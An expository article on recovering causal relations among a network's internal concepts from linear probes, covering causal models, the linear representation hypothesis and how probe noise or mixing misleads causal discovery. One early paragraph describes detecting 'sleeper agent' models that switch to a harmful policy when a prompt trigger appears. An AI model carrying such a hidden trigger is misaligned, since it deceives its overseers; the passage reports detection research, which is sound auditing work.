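# Recovering causal relations among a neural network's internal concepts from linear probes

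## Probes, concepts and the causal question

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called activations. A language model takes in text as small pieces called tokens and predicts the next one, and each token has its own activation vector at every layer. The entries of that vector have no labels, but people who study or audit these models want to know whether it contains information about particular concepts. A concept is a variable that a person can name, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement.

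The usual tool for finding a concept in a network is the linear probe. To find the concept of rain, for example, a researcher collects sentences that imply rain and sentences that do not, runs the network on them, and stores each sentence's activation vector x from one layer and one token. The researcher then fits weights w so that the weighted sum w·x predicts whether the sentence implies rain. The probe's output for a new input is its readout. With activations x = (2, −1, 0.5) and weights w = (1, 1, 2), the readout is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Real probes use vectors with thousands of entries and usually add a constant to the sum.

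Probes can be very accurate. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a harmful policy. The detector's weights were just the difference between the average activations on two small sets of prompts that had nothing to do with the trigger. It distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. Barez and colleagues take such accuracy to show only that the concept can be decoded from the activations. The network may not use it, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing.

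The readout from one linear probe is evidence about whether a concept is present. Readouts of several concepts raise the harder question of whether they can show which concepts cause which, and the answer depends on what "cause" means.

### Structural causal models

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, works with five variables: the season, whether rain falls, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation,

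$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, \varepsilon_i),$$

where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and ε_i for noise, meaning everything else that affects it. Wetness is a function of rain, sprinkler and noise; slipperiness is a function of wetness and noise. The causal graph draws an arrow from each parent to its child. It has no arrow from season to slipperiness, because the season makes pavements slippery only by way of water on the ground.

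Each equation represents a separate mechanism that someone could interfere with, so the equations do more than describe correlations. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, turning the sprinkler on by hand, written do(sprinkler = on), replaces the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = on". Only wetness and slipperiness can change as a result. Noticing that the sprinkler is on suggests that the season is dry and rain is less likely, but turning it on by hand is not evidence of either.

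Invented numbers can illustrate the gap. Ignoring the season, suppose it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler independently runs on 20%, and the street is wet whenever either happens, which is 44% of days. The same equations give the probability of rain in three cases. Someone who sees a wet street should raise it from 30% to 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. Someone who hoses the street down should leave it at 30%. Someone who sees a wet street and then notices the sprinkler running should return to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

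A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when someone hoses a street so that it is wet whatever the weather. A soft intervention changes the effect of those causes without removing it. For example, laying porous paving means that rain still wets the street, but less.

### Three meanings of "A causes B" in a network

Suppose a language model processes the text "The street is wet, so last night it probably", and probes find both wetness and rain in its activations. The sentence "rain causes wetness in this model" could then mean three different things.

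A causal relation between a network's concepts could mean a *worldly relation* that the model has learned from its training text, such as rain wetting streets. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests for this kind of knowledge. It uses matched pairs of prompts, one asking whether c causes e and the other whether e causes c. For each prompt, it compares the output of a linear probe on the model's activations with the model's Yes or No answer from the same run. The probe could recover the causal direction where the model's answer failed to express it. Such a probe treats "c causes e" as one concept, a proposition that may be true or false, and does not find a causal link between the model's internal quantities for c and e.

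It could also mean a *computed step*, in which the network works out one quantity and then uses it to work out another. In the example, the model gets the word "wet" from the prompt, so wetness is available early, and the model has to infer rain. The computed arrow therefore runs from wetness to rain, the opposite of the causal direction in the world. The example is stipulated, but any system that reasons from evidence to explanation works in this direction. Pearl and Russell make the same distinction in *Bayesian Networks*, a handbook chapter from about 2000. They write that the arrows in their diagrams stand for causal connections in the world and "not the flow of information during reasoning", which can follow an arrow or go against it.

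Or it could mean an *effect on the output*, where changing the internal quantity changes the text. The best-known case is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained on product reviews. When they fixed its value while the network generated text, the text took on the corresponding sentiment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats the neuron as a model of the reviewer's mood that causally affects one aspect of the output, but an incomplete model, because the neuron alone does not generally determine the next character.

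A network can compute a value that has no effect on its output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, build a tiny network that shows this. It takes three numbers i, j and k and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle unit affects the output. On the input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, because the network computes that sum there, but setting that unit to 100 would leave the output at 6.

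Nor does training force the computed step to agree with the worldly relation. A language model learns to predict text, and prediction from wetness to rain needs only the probability of rain given a wet street, which Bayes' rule supplies whichever way the world's arrow points. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues something similar about word order. For stationary sources, the lowest achievable prediction error is the same whether a model processes sequences forwards or backwards, so the training objective is blind to asymmetries between the two directions. (Engineers do call these models "causal", but that paper uses the word only in their sense: a mask keeps each token's computation from using later tokens.)

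*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) divides language tasks into causal ones, which predict an effect from its cause, and anticausal ones, which predict a cause from its effect, and notes that datasets often mix the two without distinguishing them. Given "It rained all night, so the street is", a model must infer wetness from rain. If the prompt mentions the wet street first, the model must infer rain from wetness, even though rain is still the cause. The direction of the relation inside the model may therefore depend on the kind of prompt. In a dataset that pools both kinds, the probe readouts for rain and wetness will rise and fall together, without showing which came first in any given run.

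Researchers' wording often leaves open which claim they are making. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported evidence supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field rather than to unreliable findings. Their annotation is a pilot and relies on judgement about how a reader would interpret a verb, so the proportion is only a rough estimate.

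### Why one activation vector contains no computed arrow

Suppose an auditor fits a rain probe and a wetness probe to the same activation vector x, taken from one layer at one token. The probes' readouts, w_rain·x and w_wet·x, correlate strongly over many sentences. Could one readout be causing the other?

No operation in the network computes the wetness readout from the rain readout. Both readouts are sums over the entries of x, which the network has already computed.

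Adding a vector v to the activations x moves the wetness readout by w_wet·v and the rain readout by w_rain·v. Unless the two weight vectors are parallel, some v moves the rain readout and leaves the wetness readout unchanged. If the auditor instead pushes along the rain probe's weights, the wetness readout will probably move too, by w_rain·w_wet, which can look like an effect of rain on wetness. But pushing along the wetness probe's weights moves the rain readout by the same amount. With w_rain = (1, 0) and w_wet = (0.6, 0.8), both shifts are 0.6. Because the overlap between the two weight vectors is symmetric, it cannot show whether rain affects wetness or wetness affects rain.

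Computed relations have to cross from one activation vector to another, and the architecture limits how. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, each layer's activations are a function of the layer before:

$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}).$$

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, that function has two parts. Barez and colleagues write the update as

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h'_l),$$

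where the attention part moves information between tokens and the MLP part (a small network of its own) transforms each token's vector separately. So wetness at the token "wet" in network layer 10 can contribute to rain at the token "probably" in layer 14. The reverse is impossible within that run, because the computation goes up through the layers and the mask lets information pass only towards later tokens. Two tokens at the same layer have no arrow between them either, since both get their activations from the layer below; a step across tokens is also a step up. The one way back down is through the text. When the model produces a word, that word becomes part of the input and starts again at the bottom, as a new token.

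A claim that the network computes one concept from another must therefore specify two locations, a layer and token for the cause and another layer and token for the effect. A correlation between probe readouts at a single location may reflect how rain and wetness occur together in the text, or how earlier layers derived one from the other. It cannot reflect a computation within that vector.

### The formal problem

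The mathematical version of the question puts a causal model underneath the activations. There are K concepts with values z = (z_1, …, z_K), and

$$z_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, \varepsilon_i), \qquad x = Hz, \qquad \text{readout} = w \cdot x .$$

The functions f_i are usually nonlinear. For example, light rain wets a dry street quickly, but after a while more rain makes no difference. The step from concepts to activations is linear, with a fixed matrix H multiplying the concept values. Barez and colleagues call linearity a useful approximation in some settings; why it may hold in trained networks, and where it fails, is a separate question. The auditor has the activations x and labels for some of the concepts, and must recover the graph from the readouts without knowing H or the functions f_i.

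A small example shows how the two kinds of relation can coexist. Let z_1 be rainfall in millimetres and let z_2 = 1 − exp(−z_1/2) be wetness, leaving out the noise. Doubling the rainfall from two to four millimetres raises wetness only from 0.63 to 0.86. Now let the activation vector be x = (z_1, z_2, z_1 + z_2), which is (2, 0.63, 2.63) at two millimetres. The probes w = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, −1, 1) both return the rainfall exactly, whatever the relation between rainfall and wetness. The probe w = (0, 0, 1) returns their sum.

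In general, the readout equals (wᵀH)z, a weighted sum of concept values. It isolates concept i when wᵀH has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Such weights exist for every concept only if the columns of H are linearly independent, which requires x to have at least as many entries as there are concepts. This is a substantial assumption about a language model, because networks may represent far more features than their vectors have entries. Barez and colleagues treat this "superposition" hypothesis as unproven.

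The setup comes from causal representation learning, which *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) traces back to factor analysis in statistics. The paper also starts from observations that are a matrix times hidden variables, plus noise. In its measurement model, hidden variables cause the observed ones, and the observed ones cause nothing. One of its examples is gene activity, where the hidden variables are biological processes that drive many genes at once. The model fits this example naturally because the processes do produce the measurements. In a neural network, the layer below produces the activations, and "concept values cause x" is a convenient description of the result. That description may be a good one, but it needs justification.

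The arrows among the z's also need an interpretation. The equation for z_2 describes how concept values come to vary together across inputs. It cannot describe a step the network carries out within x, because every z is encoded in that same vector and the earlier point about single vectors applies. The variation may come from a relation in the world, as reflected in the text, or it may summarize computation in lower layers. A method that infers a graph from one layer's readouts could recover the graph exactly without determining which of these it represents.

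### Graphs that association cannot tell apart

The causal graph is identifiable from the readouts if perfect probes and unlimited text would be enough to determine it. Pearl defines a quantity as identifiable within a class of models if any two models in the class that give the observed variables the same distribution also agree on that quantity. The models consistent with the evidence form an equivalence class. Which models belong to it depends on the kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

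Moran and Aragam distinguish two easily confused problems. Statistical identifiability is whether the data determine H and the hidden variables z. Without labels, they may not. If two concepts are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, one can rotate them by any angle, rotate H to compensate, and get the same distribution of activations. Labels help a probe here by identifying the direction that corresponds to "rain". Causal identifiability is whether the data determine the graph over the hidden variables, and even perfect knowledge of z is not enough to determine that graph.

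Two concepts are enough to see why. The joint distribution of rain and wetness splits up in two ways:

$$p(r, w) = p(r)\,p(w \mid r) = p(w)\,p(r \mid w).$$

In the sprinkler example above, the probability of a day with rain and a wet street is P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, or equivalently P(wet) × P(rain | wet) = 0.44 × 0.68 ≈ 0.30. The first product fits the graph rain → wet and the second fits wet → rain. Pearl and Russell make the same point with fire and smoke. An arrow in either direction can represent any joint distribution of the two, but only fire → smoke correctly predicts what happens when somebody puts out the fire.

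With three concepts, association starts to exclude some graphs. Let A be rain, B wetness and C slipperiness. The data show all three going together, and they show that once B is known, A has nothing further to add about C. The true chain A → B → C has this pattern. So does the reversed chain A ← B ← C, and so does the graph A ← B → C, in which B is a common cause. Bayes' rule turns each factorisation into the others:

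$$p(a)\,p(b \mid a)\,p(c \mid b) = p(c)\,p(b \mid c)\,p(a \mid b) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)\,p(c \mid b).$$

No amount of passively collected data separates the three unless something further restricts the functions or the noise. Interventions separate them easily:

| Graph | Setting A by hand can change | Setting B by hand can change |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B and C | C |
| A ← B ← C | nothing else | A |
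| A ← B → C | nothing else | A and C |

We can reject the reversed chain, in which slippery pavements cause rain, because we already know how weather works. We may have no such outside knowledge about how concepts inside a network affect each other, such as "the user is testing me" and "this request is harmful".

A fourth arrangement, A → B ← C, can be distinguished by its associations. The two causes, A and C, can be independent of each other but become dependent once the effect, B, is known. Pearl and Russell give the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever either lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell has rung and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Rain and the sprinkler are related to the wet street in the same way once the season is held fixed. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs without cycles can represent exactly the same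 distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where two arrows enter one variable from causes that have no arrow between them. Association can therefore determine the direction of some arrows in a larger graph and leave others open.

The theorem assumes that the graph includes every common cause, but a set of probes may miss some. A third variable that drives both A and B could equally explain a correlation between them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Some other concept in earlier layers might influence both those activations and the refusal. Similarly, an auditor might find that wetness at layer 10 predicts rain at layer 14. The order of the layers rules out an arrow from the later readout to the earlier one, but the phrase "after the storm", processed at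 layer 3, could have caused both.

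## When concepts can be read linearly, and what the readout measures

The formal problem assumed that a layer's activations are a fixed matrix times the concept values, x = Hz. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models approximately satisfy this equation, at least for many concepts, even though they are not designed to. Where the hypothesis fails for a concept, a linear probe measures that concept incorrectly, and any causal graph built from the readouts is based on incorrect measurements.

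### Versions of the hypothesis

The idea grew out of word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier models assigned to single words. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. The pattern was inconsistent, though. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 612 papers through 2025 that use the hypothesis's name, all but five from 2023 or later. They trace the surge to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

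Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made this more precise in 2023 by separating three claims about a concept. The first is that the concept is a *direction*, meaning that the differences within pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way. The second is that a *probe* can measure the concept with a weighted sum of activations. The third is that the concept has a *steering vector*, which changes the concept in the model's output when added to the activations.

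A concept's steering vector and its probe can point in different directions. If one more unit of rain moves the activations by (1, 0) and one more unit of wetness moves them by (0.6, 0.8), the steering vector for rain is (1, 0), but the probe that reads rain and ignores wetness is (1, −0.75), since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable rule for measuring angles, which they called the causal inner product, makes the two agree. Part of their evidence was that unrelated concepts are perpendicular under this rule. Later critics pointed out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

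The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, is false. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers in addition problems on a spiral. Reading a position on a circle takes two readouts, such as its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always treat a concept that fails the test as an exception.

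A failed probe may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying the piece on a square as black or white, but 99% when classifying it as "my piece" or "your piece". Whether a relation is linear also seems to depend on the training data. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives, and this difference correlated with how often the two names occur together in the training text.

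A few researchers have tested the hypothesis statistically. Guo and colleagues found that embeddings line up with attributes such as age and occupation clearly better than when the pairings are shuffled. Reizinger and colleagues showed that linear decoders applied to two vision networks predict human-annotated image attributes well above chance. Such tests can reject the idea that there is no linear structure, but they cannot establish that a concept's representation is linear throughout. Lee and colleagues point out that the results also depend on assumptions about what embeddings would look like without linear structure.

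Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a location in it, a concept f and a distribution D of texts. Writing x(t) for the activations that a text t produces at that location, the concept is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W x(t) + b,\; f(t)\big)\big] \le \tau,$$

where τ is an error that the researcher has agreed in advance to tolerate. Whether the network uses the representation is a separate claim, which needs an intervention. For someone who hopes to recover a causal graph over ten concepts, the definition sets ten conditions, and all of them have to hold at the locations and on the texts from which the readouts come.

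### What next-token training puts into the last layer

One kind of linearity follows directly from how language models produce their output. At the last layer, the model multiplies its activations by a weight vector u_y for each possible next token y and converts the results into probabilities. Comparing two tokens cancels the normalising constant:

$$x(t)\cdot(u_1 - u_0) = \log \frac{p(y_1 \mid t)}{p(y_0 \mid t)}.$$

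Suppose the text ends by asking whether it rained last night, and the answer in the training data is always a truthful "yes" or "no". In a fully trained model, the difference between the weight vectors for "yes" and "no" is then a perfect rain probe. Its readout is the log odds of rain given the text. With the numbers from the sprinkler example, the readout is −0.85 when the text gives no evidence (a 30% chance of rain) and 0.76 when the text mentions a wet street (68%).

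Most concepts have no pair of tokens to themselves. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to extend the result to them. They assume that unobserved, discrete concepts c, with any acyclic causal graph among them, generate both the text so far and the next token, and that these two are independent once c is known:

$$p(t, y) = \sum_c p(t \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

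Their theorem then relates the last layer's activations to the posterior, the probability of each combination of concept values given the text:

$$x(t) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid t)\big]_i + b .$$

The vector in brackets has one entry for every possible combination c_i. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts.

The proof begins by assuming that training has succeeded, so that the model's probabilities for the next token are the true ones. Bayes' rule gives, for any combination c,

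$$\log p(y \mid t) = \log p(c \mid t) + \log p(y \mid c) - \log p(c \mid t, y).$$

The left side does not depend on c, so averaging both sides over p(c | y) leaves it unchanged. On the right, the first term becomes a weighted sum of log posteriors, with weights that do not depend on the text, the second becomes a constant, and the third is a remainder. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y_0 removes the normalising constant, as before. Each further token gives one linear equation for x(t), so a model with d dimensions needs d + 1 "anchor" tokens. If the differences between their weight vectors are linearly independent, which is nearly certain in practice, the equations have a unique solution.

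The algebra so far is exact. Dropping the remainder makes the result approximate, and the theorem needs three further conditions to justify that step. First, the text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, with an error probability ε close to zero. Second, different anchor tokens must imply similar distributions over the concepts, and the distance between these distributions must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Third, swapping one anchor token for another must change log p(c | t, y) by at most a small number δ.

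The condition on δ is much stronger than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the change it limits equals

$$\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid c)}{p(y_0 \mid c)} - \log\frac{p(y_1 \mid t)}{p(y_0 \mid t)} .$$

The first part does not depend on the text. If the difference stays below δ for every c and every t, the log odds of the two anchor tokens can vary by at most 2δ from one text to another. Those log odds determine the activations, so the theorem's error bound is about as large as the variation it is meant to explain. Restricting the condition to concept values that are plausible for a given text might solve the problem. Liu and colleagues describe the condition in roughly those terms, but their proof also averages over implausible values. The theorem is better taken as a reason to expect log posteriors in the last layer than as a guarantee of finding them.

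The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Liu and colleagues simulated random graphs of binary concepts and trained small networks to predict a hidden variable from the visible ones. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as more visible variables carried information about them. For real models, they used 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they computed the average difference between the two sides of the pairs and trained a probe. In Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, each concept's difference aligned with its own probe and much less with the other 26, as it should if the theory is right. For Pythia and Llama 2, they also compared this pattern with a baseline from shuffled labels and confirmed that it held when the differences and probes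 came from separate halves of the pairs. Eight more sets of pairs, including one for true against false (such as "authentic" and "fake"), gave similar but noisier results.

This confirms that two ways of finding a concept's direction agree. It does not test whether readouts are log posteriors, because many other roughly linear codes would also pass. Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions directly, using probe outputs in place of the posterior. Their proxy for ε was 0.75, although the theorem needs a value near zero. The remainder they reported, which is the product of |log ε| and a measured distance, was small largely because |log 0.75| is only 0.29. With ε at 0.01, the largest distance they measured (also 0.29) would give a remainder of about 1.35 rather than 0.09.

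The theory also covers only the last layer, whereas probes tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which probing and steering for concepts such as hallucination, refusal and truthfulness worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

### A readout as a degree of belief

If the log-posterior account is even roughly right, the equation x = Hz needs amending. The matrix H mixes degrees of belief about the concepts, meaning their probabilities given the text. The concepts' actual values affect x only through the evidence for them. For example, a rain probe measures how strongly the text supports rain.

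(The probe's constant depends on its training set as well. If half of the labelled sentences imply rain, the probe will treat 50% as the starting point, where the model may start from 30%. This shifts every readout by the same amount and does no harm to correlations.)

The distinction matters for causal inference because beliefs can be correlated when the things they are about are not. In the sprinkler example, with the season left out, rain and the sprinkler are independent and neither causes the other. An ideal reader's beliefs still move together:

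| What the text reports | Probability of rain | Probability that the sprinkler ran |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 30% | 20% |
| The street is dry | 0% | 0% |
| The street is wet | 68% | 45% |
| The street is wet and the sprinkler ran | 30% | 100% |

Across texts that report only whether the street is wet or dry, the two beliefs are either both high or both zero, so they are perfectly correlated. The last two rows show that the correlation is negative across texts that all report a wet street and sometimes also mention the sprinkler. An auditor could get either sign from the same model by choosing different texts.

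A standard identity shows where the extra correlation comes from. For two concepts with values z_1 and z_2,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 \mid t],\, \mathbb{E}[z_2 \mid t]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2 \mid t)\big].$$

The left side is the covariance of the concepts themselves, and the first term on the right is the covariance of the beliefs. In the texts about wet and dry streets, the covariance of the beliefs is 0.076. The last term is −0.076, because when the street is wet, the truth of one explanation makes the other less likely. The total is therefore zero, as expected for independent events. The auditor sees only the beliefs, whose covariance equals that of the concepts when the last term is zero, for example when every text makes it certain whether each concept is true.

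Two readouts may be correlated only because the same words are evidence about both concepts, even when the probes are flawless and the model is perfectly trained.

### More concepts than dimensions

As discussed in the previous section, separate readouts for all concepts require at least as many activation entries as concepts. When a network has fewer entries than concepts, what it does depends on what its task requires.

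*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses a network that learns to classify inputs. An invertible, possibly highly nonlinear function generates each input from hidden variables z, and the log odds between any two labels are weighted sums of z. W* is the matrix of those weights, and its rank n′ is the number of independent weighted sums on which the labels depend. The network turns an input into m activations h(z) and applies a linear output layer U to them.

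When m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^* ,$$

where the output layer ignores ν(z). The reason is simple. A network with enough dimensions can match the true label probabilities exactly. The log odds between two labels are then linear in z according to the true model and linear in h(z) according to the network, so the part of h(z) that the output layer uses has to be linear in z. The ignored part can take any form.

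When m is smaller than n′, the best network is generically nonlinear. A linear map into too few dimensions gives the same activations to values of z that require different predictions, and Zhou and Klindt prove that making the map nonlinear lowers the loss. In their simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both kinds matched the true probabilities almost perfectly at eight and ten.

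The number of concepts can exceed the threshold n′. Suppose three concepts share two activation entries, x = (z_1 + z_3, z_2 + z_3). The activations are linear in the concepts, but no linear probe can isolate the first one. The weights (1, 0) return z_1 + z_3, and removing z_3 brings in z_2. If only one concept is active at a time, the activations still determine which one. A vector of (2, 0) means the first concept, (0, 2) the second and (2, 2) the third. Reading them this way requires searching for the explanation with the fewest active concepts, which a weighted sum cannot do. In a simulation with more hidden variables (n) than the labels' weights could separate, Zhou and Klindt found that ordinary linear decoding recovered only about n′/n of the variance. With twelve concepts and a rank of eight, that would be two thirds. A sparse decoder trained on the true values recovered nearly all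 of the variance.

A next-token predictor is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the theorem is relevant to the last layer of a language model. But n′ is unknown for real text. The theorem also requires each input to determine the concepts behind it, and real text does not always do so.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) look for the source of linearity in the transformer's design. Attention passes information between tokens through linear maps, and the output layer is also linear. They prove that if such a map decodes a feature, the relevant part of the activations lies in the same subspace in every context. The proof is short because their definition of a feature already requires that some weighted sum recover it. The theorem therefore describes what linear decoding involves but doesn't show that any particular concept can be decoded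 linearly. A concept that only the transformer's MLP layers use could take another form, because those layers combine many weighted sums nonlinearly.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. A network can evidently hold the information it needs in a form that linear probes largely miss, if nothing downstream requires a linear form.

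Saurez and colleagues argue that tokens must share directions when a network is short of dimensions. A vocabulary is far larger than the number of activation entries, so each token's output weights become a sum of reusable directions such as "country" or "French". The directions overlap, but this causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. Projecting an activation onto one direction measures the intended concept plus a contribution from every active concept whose direction is not perpendicular to it. The result can be accurate enough to detect the intended concept even though other concepts affect it.

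Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to undo the mixing without labels. They start from a variant of the log-posterior theorem in which each concept contributes its own log posterior, provided that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about any of the concepts. Many sets of components, mixed in different ways, can produce the same activations, and there are even more such sets when concepts outnumber dimensions. To choose among them, the method favors solutions in which few concepts are probable at once. In Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, its best variant produced features that correlated with supervised probes at roughly 0.70 to 0.80. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, reached 0.60 to 0.70. These figures measure agreement with supervised probes, so any flaws in the probes affect them too.

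### What labels add, and what they can absorb

Labels remove much of that ambiguity by identifying the direction that corresponds to "rain", but only to the extent that the labelled examples separate rain from everything else.

Suppose one activation entry holds rain and another holds wetness, each 0 or 1, and the two agree in every training sentence. The probe (1, 0) predicts the rain labels perfectly, but so do (0, 1) and every mixture whose weights add to one. Fitting methods usually produce small weights, which here means (½, ½). This probe is also 100% accurate on similar sentences, but half of its weight is on wetness, so it returns ½ instead of 0 for a street that someone has hosed down on a dry day. A milder correlation in the training data can have a similar effect if the activations encode rain with some noise, because wetness is then useful evidence of rain.

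The probe theorem of Liu and colleagues avoids this by assuming pairs of texts that differ in one concept and agree on all others. For rain, one text might describe a hosed street on a rainy day and the other the same hosed street on a dry day. The street is wet in both, so a probe can only use rain to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues note that such pairs are hard even for human annotators to write, which is why they mostly used single words. This is hardest for causally related concepts, the ones that matter here. If rain causes wetness, ordinary text that changes one will usually change the other, so the writer has to invent a situation in which only one changes.

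A rain probe's readout can thus rise with wetness for two reasons. The probe may also be measuring wetness, or it may correctly reflect that a wet street makes rain more likely. Texts that state whether it rained can distinguish the two. Given "the street is wet because someone hosed it, and it has not rained for a week", the probability of rain is near zero, so a probe that measures only rain should return a low value on a well-trained model. A probe that also measures wetness will still return a raised value.

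## How noise and mixing in probes mislead causal inference

A standard causal discovery method takes a table with one column per variable and returns a causal graph, or as much of one as the data determine. If an auditor fills the columns with probe readouts, the method treats each readout as the concept itself. Fairly small errors in the readouts can then add or remove links in the graph.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews the main methods, including the classic PC algorithm. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes the link between A and C if they are independent, or become independent once B is known. It then orients the links it can, such as those from two independent causes (the two coins) to their shared effect (the bell).

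When the data follow a joint normal distribution, a suitable test is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between A and C after subtracting the best linear prediction of each from B:

$$\rho_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AC}-\rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} .$$

PC deletes the link if this is zero, or too close to zero to tell. The next three examples use invented numbers.

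### A noisy readout adds a link

Let rain (A) cause wetness (B) and wetness cause slipperiness (C), with linear effects and a correlation of 0.8 at each step. Rain and slipperiness then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The numerator above is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, so PC correctly deletes the link between A and C.

Now replace wetness with a probe readout whose reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance comes from wetness and 20% from independent noise. This is a good probe, with a correlation of 0.89 with the concept. But its correlations with A and C are only 0.8 × √0.8 ≈ 0.72, and the partial correlation becomes

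$$\frac{0.64-0.512}{1-0.512} \approx 0.26 .$$

PC keeps the direct link between rain and slipperiness, as if rain made streets slippery by some route other than water. It does so because the noisy readout leaves some doubt about how wet the street is, and knowing whether it rained reduces that doubt.

More data makes this worse. A test at the 5% level would usually miss a partial correlation of 0.26 with 30 texts, usually detect it with 100, and almost always detect it with 1,000. The test is correct that A and C remain dependent given the readout, but the causal question is whether they remain dependent given the concept that the readout measures.

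*Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2017) derives the general formula. If γ² is the noise variance divided by the concept's variance (0.25 here) and ρ is the correlation at each step, the false partial correlation is γ²ρ²/(1 + γ² − ρ²). As the noise grows, this value rises towards ρ² and the true links weaken. At a reliability of 0.5, the false link between A and C has a partial correlation of 0.47, while the two true links have only 0.32 each. Noise in the other readouts weakens the false link but does not remove it. If all three have a reliability of 0.8, its partial correlation is still 0.17.

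In small samples, noise can also reverse an arrow. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (Dai, Spirtes and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of factory emissions that worsen the air, which harms people's lungs. With noisy measurements of all three, emissions and lung disease may look independent. If the true correlation is 0.5 at each step and every measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlations are 0.25 for neighbours in the chain and 0.125 for the two ends. With 150 observations, a correlation must be about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level, so a test will usually detect the correlations between neighbours but miss the one between the ends. PC then outputs a graph in which emissions and lung disease are independent causes of bad air.

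### A mixed readout links unrelated concepts

A readout is mixed if it responds to a second concept as well as the intended one. Let X and Y be independent, each with variance 1, and suppose the probe for X returns X + 0.3Y. Its correlation with Y is 0.3/√1.09 ≈ 0.29, so PC will link X and Y even though they are independent. The usual check would not reveal the problem, because the readout's correlation with X is 0.96.

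If X is rain and Y is the sprinkler, the false link between them also prevents PC from recovering the directions in rain → wet street ← sprinkler. The two readouts now correlate, so PC links all three variables and cannot orient any of the links.

Mixing can also hide a real effect. Suppose Y equals 0.3X plus noise, and the probe for Y returns Y − 0.3X. The readout is then just the noise, and its correlation with X is zero.

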